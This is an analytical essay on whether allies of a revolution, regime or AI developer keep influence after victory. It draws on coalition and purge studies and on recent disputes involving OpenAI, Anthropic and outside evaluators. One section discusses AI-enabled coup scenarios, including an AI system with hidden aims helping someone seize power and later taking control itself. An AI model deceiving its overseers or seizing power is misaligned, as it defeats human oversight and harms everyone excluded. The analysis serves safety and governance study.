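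Finally, some allies held legal rights that nobody with force or other means of pressure would defend. Examples are Bazargan's premiership, the German cabinet majority and the OpenAI board's power of dismissal. Meng and colleagues would call such arrangements transfers of spoils, not power-sharing. Institutions of this kind are common. By their figures, 78 per cent of authoritarian regimes had a legislature during the Cold War and 92 per cent afterwards, so the existence of a legislature is weak evidence that it restrains anyone. South Africa's constitutional guarantees are the clearest exception, because the ANC obeyed the court. Anthropic's trust has not yet faced a serious dispute.

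### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Broken coalitions attract more attention than working ones. Suppose 10 in every 100 coalitions end in exclusion, and historians write about all 10 but only 5 of the other 90. Someone who read all 15 histories would conclude that two-thirds of coalitions end in exclusion, when the true share is one-tenth.

The seven cases have this problem and others. Iran and Germany were included because their partners' fate is famous, South Africa because its partners did better, and the rest because they involve a dangerous technology. Three of those four are unfinished. The number of cases that ended in exclusion therefore reflects how the cases were selected more than how lead actors usually behave.

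Studies that cover many regimes avoid part of this problem, but nearly all of them are about dictatorships, and "exclusion" means something different in each study.

### How often rulers exclude people

Paine's *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* (2019) covers authoritarian regimes from 1945 to 2010. In 43 per cent of the years, the ruling coalition centred on a personalist ruler. In 34 per cent, at least a quarter of the population belonged to politically relevant ethnic groups that held no cabinet seat or similar central post.

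Neither figure measures how often allies lose their places. Many of the excluded ethnic groups may never have supported the ruler, and each year is counted separately, so a regime that lasts for decades counts many times. The personalist share is not a rate of purges either. *Personalism and Purges*, an analysis of 109 autocracies from 1946 to 2008, finds that personalist regimes are no more likely than others to purge their elites. One possible reason is that a ruler who already dominates has fewer people left worth removing.

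Paine's figures show why a ruler might hesitate to exclude a group. Regimes that shut out at least a quarter of the population had armed conflict in 30 per cent of years, against 15 per cent for broader regimes. But inclusion is also risky, since African ethnic groups with central posts were 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup. These are correlations, and a ruler may shut a group out because of a civil war.

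Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, followed individual cabinet members under 402 autocratic leaders in 109 countries between 1967 and 2020. In the median case, about one top official in seven left the cabinet each year. If every official faced that risk every year, more than half of a cabinet would be gone within five years. They counted nearly all departures as dismissals, because the data do not reliably distinguish deaths and retirements. Bazargan's resignation would therefore count as a dismissal.

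A similar share of officials moved to another post each year. Mobutu Sese Seko, the ruler of Zaire, reshuffled his cabinet 60 times. Baturo and Olar argue that moving officials breaks up their networks of supporters while reassuring them that they still have a place. An ally may thus keep a salary and a title but lose the connections that made the post influential.

Leaders who relied on dismissals tended to lose power sooner than those who relied on reshuffles. The comparison adjusts for failed coups and several measures of a leader's strength, but leaders in trouble may still dismiss more people for reasons not measured in the data. If the result is causal, dismissing allies shortens a ruler's time in power because those who remain start to expect the same treatment.

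### Who goes, and when

*Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2024) uses a much stricter definition. It covers 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that took power between 1948 and 2000 through coups that replaced the whole ruling group. A member counts as purged only if the dictator expelled him from the ruling body and he lost every other powerful office. This happened to 31 of them, or 10.7 per cent.

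That share covers the first leader's whole time in power, not a single year, and a dozen of those leaders lasted less than a year. The definition also leaves out gentler removals. Babrak Karmal, the second-in-command of Afghanistan's communist government in 1978, lost his place on the ruling body and went to Prague as ambassador. He does not count as purged, because he stayed on the party's Central Committee.

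Members who had played a leading part in the coup were more likely to lose everything (16.5 per cent, compared with 8.1 per cent of other members). Soldiers and security officials account for the entire difference.

| Background | Leading plotters purged | Others purged |
|---|---|---|
| Military or security | 14 of 82 (17.1%) | 4 of 114 (3.5%) |
| Civilian | 1 of 9 (11.1%) | 12 of 84 (14.3%) |

An officer who had helped to plan the coup was almost five times as likely to be purged as one who had not. Goldring and Matthews explain that the willingness to overthrow a leader, which had made such officers valuable before the coup, made them dangerous to the new dictator. Other officers were fairly safe because the dictator needed them against popular unrest and foreign enemies. The sample is small, though, and Goldring and Matthews chose the ruling bodies for variety and good records rather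 than at random. The nine civilian plotters are too few to support any conclusion, especially since five came from Czechoslovakia.

Sudduth argues that dictators purge the military when a coup is least likely to succeed, including just after a coup has brought them to power, rather than when they most fear one. Suppose a group of officers would have a 30 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler today and a 60 per cent chance next year. If he dismisses enough of them to halve next year's chance, they face 30 per cent either way and gain nothing by striking at once. Sudduth's data on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 support this argument about timing. The period just after a shared victory can therefore be the most dangerous time for an ally.

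Useful skills offer some protection. *Purging to transform the post-colonial state* traces 674 senior officials in Egypt after army officers seized power in July 1952. The new rulers were more likely to keep experienced and university-educated officials and to purge those who were very senior or had ties to the deposed king. These officials were inherited staff rather than allies of the winners, so they resemble South Africa's old officials more than Khomeini's liberals. Even so, their expertise often outweighed their service to the other side.

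### Revolutions that keep their commanders

*A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) identifies 20 revolutionary regimes among 355 autocracies since 1900. A regime qualifies if a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrew the old regime and then tried to remake society. Iran qualifies. Nazi Germany does not, because Hitler took office through existing institutions, and neither does South Africa, because the state remained intact.

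Seventy-one per cent of the revolutionary regimes survived for at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of the non-revolutionary ones. Levitsky and Way attribute this largely to the wars that followed 17 of the 20 revolutions. War gave the new rulers an excuse to destroy rival organisations and the means to do it. The Bolsheviks, for example, eliminated Russia's other socialist parties during the civil war. Regimes that avoided such conflicts by compromising, as in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, left more rivals in place and were less stable.

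Purges within the revolutionary elite were rarer than the famous examples suggest. Stalin removed 90 per cent of his top officers in 1937 and 1938, but Levitsky and Way find no purges of the ruling elite in Cuba, Mozambique, Nicaragua or Vietnam. Meng and Paine find that regimes founded by rebels often share power with their military commanders and last. This seems to contradict the finding that coup plotters are especially at risk. The difference is probably because plotters need to cooperate only until they seize power, while rebel commanders may have fought together for years and then lead an army that their own movement created. The new ruler therefore has more reason to trust rebel commanders and would find it harder to do without them.

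What happens to a revolution's allies may therefore depend largely on whether they belong to the armed organisation at its centre. In Iran, Bazargan's liberals and the Tudeh did not, and their fate resembles that of the Russian socialists, which suggests that the Iranian case was not unusual. But Levitsky and Way count regimes, not allied parties, so their figures cannot show what share of such parties survived.

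### What the data miss about policy

None of these studies records whether an ally got the policy it wanted. Paine would count an ethnic group with a minister as included even if the cabinet ignored all the minister's proposals. Goldring and Matthews, Baturo and Olar, and Sudduth all track people who hold office. Szilard never sat in a ruling body, so he would not appear in data like theirs. The South African unions' defeat over economic policy would not appear either, because the unions kept their place in the alliance. If an adviser lost his post after the ruler had adopted his whole programme, the data would show only that he lost his post.

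The statistics therefore cover removal and punishment but include almost nothing about ignored advice or withheld information. Those milder losses can matter most to an ally who wanted a policy. The data are not enough to determine whether they are more or less common than purges.

### Which allies kept something

The partners in the Iranian and German cases suffered the worst losses. Both groups faced a leader who commanded armed force and whom no court would stop. In the other five cases, courts or elected legislatures limited what the lead actor could do to its critics. Whatever bargain the allies had made, that difference alone may explain why some went to prison and others only lost a seat or an argument.

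Comparisons within a single case are more useful, because the country and often the lead actor stay the same. In 1996 the ANC obeyed a court that protected its old enemies' rights, but it set aside its allies' economic programme, which no court could enforce. The atomic scientists' petition failed in July 1945, but they won a civilian commission the next year, after the end of the war gave them leverage. Trump ended the reporting duty on his first day back in office, but could not keep his government-wide ban on Anthropic after a judge ruled against it.

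In each of these comparisons, the allies who did better had either an enforcer that the lead actor obeyed or something the lead actor still needed. Loyalty does not distinguish them from the allies who did worse. The Tudeh did worse although it was loyal to Khomeini almost to the end, while the National Party did better after spending decades fighting the ANC.

The kind of leverage may matter as much as the amount. Meng and colleagues argue that a ruler shares power only with someone who can punish a broken promise and who will refrain from punishing the ruler if the promise is kept. South Africa's officials could obstruct the new government but had little prospect of replacing it. Röhm's SA and the coup-plotting officers could threaten the leader himself, and many of them were punished for it. An ally is probably safest when it can obstruct the lead actor but not replace it.

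This conclusion rests on a handful of comparisons, and each has a rival explanation. Judges can rule on a legal right more easily than on an economic strategy, and the scientists succeeded in 1946 partly because unions and women's groups joined them. The conditions also tend to occur together. South Africa's old elite had access to a court, had skills that the ANC needed and faced a ruling party willing to obey judges, so we cannot tell from this case which of these was essential. If each of the six mechanisms is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover only a few of them. A lead actor that needed nothing from its allies, answered to no court and still kept its promises would be strong evidence against the argument, but a sample of well-known disputes could easily leave out such an actor.

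## Does the pattern hold for those who back one AI developer or regulator?

Allies in the earlier cases did better when the lead actor obeyed a court or still needed something from them. AI may change what a lead actor needs, because it can do more and more of the work that allies do.

### How AI could remove the need for allies

Khomeini needed men to serve in the Revolutionary Guard, and the ANC needed the old government's officials. Rulers have always depended on such people after winning, and those people could refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could end this dependence. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and obeyed only one person or a small group, a leader who had taken power with human help could then replace everyone, including his closest allies.

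In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that officers who had seized power in Ghana eventually handed it back to a more democratic government because discontent was widespread and the country could not function without the rest of society's cooperation. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI might not need that cooperation. Davidson also describes a milder restraint on leaders who want more power. They usually have to justify it in terms that many supporters can accept, but they don't have to justify it to an AI system that simply follows instructions.

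*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument and cites Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues. Their selectorate model predicts that a leader who needs few supporters will give them private benefits instead of providing public goods. If AI reduced the number of supporters a leader needed, people could lose a public good they wanted even if they had never been her allies.

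A company's backers could lose their leverage without a coup. If 1,000 researchers do all of a developer's research and 100 resign in protest, the company loses about a tenth of its research output. If AI later does 90 per cent of the work, the same resignations reduce output by about 1 per cent. This may already be starting, since Amodei attributes the faster progress since mid-2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

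The 1 per cent figure holds only if the remaining researchers or the AI can take over the others' work. If people still had to do one essential task, such as deciding whether a model was safe to train further, all the other work would have to wait for them. Their leverage would grow as AI took over everything else, then disappear once AI could do that task too. Because their leverage would grow until then, researchers in that position could easily believe they were secure.

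Hadshar applies the argument to whole societies. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she described labour as something valuable that ordinary people can always withhold. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies instead of taxes on workers might stop caring what its citizens wanted, as some oil-rich autocracies have. Elections and courts might survive but matter much less, because they developed to restrain people working at human speed.

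All this depends on AI systems being far more capable than those of early 2025 and on institutions trusting them with essential work. It also depends on the systems being obedient, and *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes that they will be. The paper argues that an authoritarian ruler cannot rely on machines' loyalty as he relies on party members' belief in a cause, so AI will make his position less secure. He would also face many citizens who had lost their jobs and had little reason to support him.

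If AI systems are hard to trust, a leader will need people who can check them, and safety researchers are the obvious candidates. But a leader who believes his AI is loyal may dismiss them, even if he is wrong. Forethought points out that a system with hidden aims might help someone seize power and only later take that power for itself.

### Why the risk may be smaller

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the technology. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform. If they are right, a government would have to change its procedures, contracts and probably its laws before it could replace officials with software, even if the software could already do their jobs.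 That would give people time to object.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that controlling AI would take up a growing share of people's jobs. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are even more sceptical. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise relations among people, and deny that AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

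The argument about slow institutions is stronger for governments and armies than for AI developers. A developer builds the tools itself, employs people who are used to them, and can adopt them without asking a legislature. Its researchers may therefore lose their leverage years before civil servants or soldiers do.

Competition also protects allies. Several companies build frontier models, so unhappy staff can move to a competitor, and a developer that expects new challengers still needs a reputation for keeping its promises. But there are few major competitors. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. This estimate measures sales rather than capability. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, but Forethought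 expects rising costs and faster AI-driven research to reduce the number of leading projects.

Courts and elections also still work. A judge lifted much of the government's boycott of Anthropic, and voters have just changed control of Congress. Hadshar told Qureshi that the strongest objection to her view is that almost everyone, including many people who are powerful today, would lose if a tiny group controlled AI, so they would all have a reason to prevent it. She replied that they might act too slowly, fail to notice, be busy with a war or unemployment, or accept money to stay out of the way. Iran's liberals and communists also had a common interest in stopping the clerics but failed to do so.

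The OpenAI case shows that allies already risk being excluded from a company, even without any advance in AI. The danger that they will lose all leverage over whoever controls the technology is still a forecast. It deserves attention now mainly because allies would have to arrange any protection before they lost that leverage.

### Is the coalition itself seeking control?

Allies can also lose influence because other people think they have too much of it. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and prefers to hire and fund people who share its worries. Ngo does not accuse its members of selfishness, and he accepts that nobody achieves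 anything without some power. But outsiders cannot easily check anyone's motives, so they judge the community by its effect on the balance of power and push back.

Ngo expects this to get harder as more people realise that control over AI is worth having, because those who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in. He recommends work that others can accept as legitimate, such as informing the public or preventing any group from gaining too much power. He also thinks decision-makers' competence matters more than whether they already worry about AI, since the evidence will persuade competent people in time. He warns against believing that it is one's job to ensure that things go well, because people who believe this try to control everyone else.

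A reader who later reviewed the post thought it had underestimated party politics. The reader expected AI safety to become a partisan issue in the United States once enough voters care about it, however cooperative its advocates are. Advocates would then have to choose between attention, which they need to pass laws, and support from both parties.

Some critics go much further than Ngo. The Dossier, a partisan American newsletter, says the safety movement plans to become "gatekeepers of the AI future", with rules that would shut out smaller companies. Its evidence is mostly that the advocates know and support one another, but they also quarrel publicly over strategy, which is evidence against such a plan. People who want more regulation have also criticized the movement. In 2023 Timnit Gebru and three other AI ethics researchers responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in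 training the largest models. As *Future Shock* recounts, they wanted the people most affected by AI to help decide how companies build it, rather than leaving the decision only to the industry and the academics who depend on its money.

Both groups of critics can have a point about authority even if they are wrong about the advocates' motives. Voters chose neither the safety coalition nor the chief executives. If the coalition gained a veto over a developer, the public's reason to ask who could remove the coalition would be as strong as the coalition's reason to ask the same about the developer.

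Ngo's argument explains the repeal of Biden's reporting duty better than the commitment problem does, because Trump had promised the advocates nothing. It also complicates the advice that allies should acquire leverage, since each board seat or large donation gives their opponents something to campaign against. Leicht describes a 2026 Democratic primary in New York in which groups for and against AI regulation spent huge sums fighting over one safety champion, Alex Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, so the result does not prove that the money hurt him. But Leicht reports that such fights are scaring other politicians away from the subject. Protections that everyone can use, such as published test results, should provoke less resistance than privileges for the coalition.

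### Can backing be right even if exclusion is likely?

A safety coalition values its own influence mainly as a way to make the technology turn out well. Backing a developer can therefore make sense even if the developer will probably drop the coalition later.

This example uses invented numbers to show what the decision depends on. Outcomes for the world range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Backing a developer raises its chance of leading by 0.1 and lowers a rival's chance by the same amount. The rival's lead would be worth 0.4. If the developer leads, it has a 0.3 chance of keeping its promises, an outcome worth 0.8. The table compares two assumptions about what happens if it breaks them.

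| | As careful as the rival | Less careful than the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the developer leads and breaks its promises | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Expected value if it leads | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52 | 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 |
| Advantage over a rival worth 0.4 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Gain from backing, before costs | 0.012 | −0.002 |

The developer has a 70 per cent chance of breaking its promises in both columns, but backing it helps in one and does harm in the other. Whether to back it depends on how it behaves after it stops listening to its supporters. With these numbers, backing it breaks even when that behaviour is worth about 0.23.

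A developer that drops its allies may well remain as careful as its rival, because its leaders may still fear the technology and customers and regulators may still restrain it. But it may become less careful, because the people it excluded were the most likely to notice a problem and object. It may also escape scrutiny for a while because outsiders remember that those people used to vouch for it.

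The gains are small enough for other effects to outweigh them. If a stronger developer makes its rivals hurry, and this lowers the value of every outcome by 0.02, even the better case becomes a loss of 0.008. Karnofsky's view that abstaining would barely slow the industry implies that this effect is small, but many opponents of the companies think it is large. The result also depends on the supporter's opinion of the rival. If the supporter valued the rival's lead at only 0.3, backing the less careful developer would bring a gain of 0.008 instead of a loss. Supporters also have other uses for their time and money, so a gain does not by itself make backing a developer the best choice.

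In the less careful case, backing the developer becomes worthwhile once the chance that it keeps its promises rises above one in three. At one in two, the gain is 0.01. A protection that makes the developer moderately more reliable could therefore make backing it worthwhile.

### Instalments and more than one ally

Supporters can keep some leverage by giving their help in stages. Suppose keeping a promise costs a developer 15 and a donor plans to give the developer 30. If the donor pays everything at once, the developer loses nothing by breaking the promise. If the donor pays 10 a year for three years, the developer still has 20 to lose after the first payment, so it keeps the promise. After the second payment it has only 10 to lose, so it breaks the promise. Instalments work best when they have no fixed end, which is why South Africa's officials and Anthropic's researchers kept leverage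 longer than any donor did.

Giving money in instalments gives a supporter less leverage over a developer that can get money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI covered three years, but OpenAI had other sources of money and would soon have far larger ones. Conditional money also makes it harder for a developer to plan, and the developer may prefer a backer who asks fewer questions. The supporter, meanwhile, has to keep checking whether the conditions still hold.

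Supporters can also back several developers and governments. Researchers unhappy at OpenAI, for example, could move to Anthropic. Spreading support also makes it harder to attack. Leicht argues that if safety money flows through many organisations with different politics, no party gains much by campaigning against it.

But an advocate who helps two leading developers equally does not change which of them is ahead, so she gives up the gain in the calculation. She gets a working relationship with whichever one wins, but she has less influence over each and may have strengthened both sides of a race. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that neither concentrated nor widely shared access to powerful AI is automatically safe, since sharing it widely makes misuse harder to monitor. Spreading support makes most sense for people who doubt they can tell which developer will stay careful.

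### Rights that outsiders can enforce

South Africa is the best evidence that legal rights can help a group that has lost power, because a court protected the old elite's guarantees after its party had left the government. The limits in Hitler's Enabling Act were also law, but no court enforced them. At OpenAI, two attorneys general can enforce the restructuring agreement, but donors and researchers have no rights under it. Musk sued in his own name, but he filed too late.

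Before it gives its support, an ally could ask for its own right to sue and a time limit for suing that starts only when it learns of a breach. This could avoid some of these problems, but it would reduce the developer's flexibility. For example, a court that enforced Anthropic's original duty to pause might have stopped the company indefinitely. Some supporters would have welcomed that, but others backed Anthropic because they wanted a careful company at the frontier.

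Courts are also slow, as Anthropic found in its case against the government. AI might eventually help with this through what *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes as "treaty bots", AI systems that both parties can inspect and that enforce an agreement between them. Such a system could solve the commitment problem if the weaker party could be sure of what it would do. But it could also hold people to an agreement that everyone had come to regret.

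### Evaluators with guaranteed access

The scientists who signed Szilard's petition had no way to find out that it never reached the president. Outside evaluators can give allies the information they need to know when to act. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees offices, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about risk would help attackers or competitors if published, so the company wants evaluators to see it and publish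 their conclusions.

These terms are better than the ones OpenAI offered a month later. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader assessment, as thezvi notes. But both companies choose their evaluators and could end the arrangement.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks, because banks admit supervisors only when the government requires it. He also expects evaluators who sit beside much better-paid staff to eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares such an arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

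METR has partly addressed this problem. It is funded by donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can probably pay its staff well. Its access is less secure than its income. The prospect of being acquired by a developer is another danger for evaluators. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a reason to be lenient.

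Only a law or an enforceable contract can guarantee evaluators access. The company must then expose its secrets to people it did not choose, and somebody has to pay for skilled evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out when Amodei made his promise that an evaluator does not slow anything down. An evaluator's findings protect allies only if staff, courts or regulators can act on them.

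### Protection for staff who speak out

Employees know things that evaluators may not think to ask about, and they still have leverage. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed the July petition made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). That is far below the 95 per cent of OpenAI's staff who forced Altman's return, but it is enough to hurt a company if the signers include people it cannot easily replace and AI has not yet taken over their work.

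Fear can keep staff from using that leverage. KJZZ reports that the three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI in their open letter to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside ones, and that the company said it agreed. Staff will find it hard to rely on that assurance until they know what the three did wrong.

Protections for employees who raise concerns must still let companies keep secrets, because a leaked method could help a reckless competitor or an attacker. A reasonable compromise would let employees take confidential concerns to a regulator or an approved evaluator, but not to the press. CNA reports that METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would serve the same purpose.

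Employees would also need a fair procedure if the company accused them of a leak. Oppenheimer received written charges and a hearing, but a commission whose chairman had opposed him made the final decision. A hearing protects employees only if someone outside the company's control decides the case. Companies would lose time to these disputes, and some people would falsely claim to have lost their jobs for raising safety concerns.

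### Laws that bind every developer

A law can preserve a policy after its supporters have lost their positions. A new president could not revoke the scientists' Atomic Energy Act by signing an order, which is how Biden's reporting requirement ended. A law also addresses Anthropic's stated reason for weakening its promises, that a careful company falls behind if its rivals carry on.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a formal model of a two-player race that helps show where laws work best. In one version, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other would take advantage. If American developers see their position this way, a law could give them the pause they want. In another version, both prefer to race, and a law would have to overcome their resistance.

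Laws can be captured by the industries they regulate. The article cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually get the regulation that suits them. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, and he would prefer that regulators enforce existing law more aggressively. A safety coalition that lets its favourite developer draft the rules may help that developer gain decisive control.

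Regulators also have to be able to measure what a law limits. Soviet and American negotiators could cap missiles because each side could count the other's by satellite, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. A legal limit on the pace of development would therefore need evaluators inside the companies. An American law would also not apply to China's developers. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook".

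In the United States, passing a federal AI law may mean losing state ones. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft that would apply the most ambitious state rules nationally and give CAISI more money, but override many state laws on AI development. Leading safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht thinks the draft deserved more serious consideration. The choice is difficult for allies who fear exclusion, because a federal law would cover every American developer, but a hostile administration could neglect to enforce it, whereas it is unlikely that all fifty states would lose interest at once.

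Safety advocates do not have the votes to pass any such law alone. They found new partners in 2026, when public anger about data centres merged with alarm over the July break-in. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says that many on the left had distrusted the safety advocates, seeing them as part of the same Silicon Valley circle as the companies. An elected government will find it harder to ignore a broad movement than a few hundred specialists. But Leicht notes that most of the advocates' partners, who include unions and child safety groups, would never give up state laws for rules that deal only with AI safety. The partners may have far more voters behind them than the specialists, and could settle for a law that omits the specialists' main concern.
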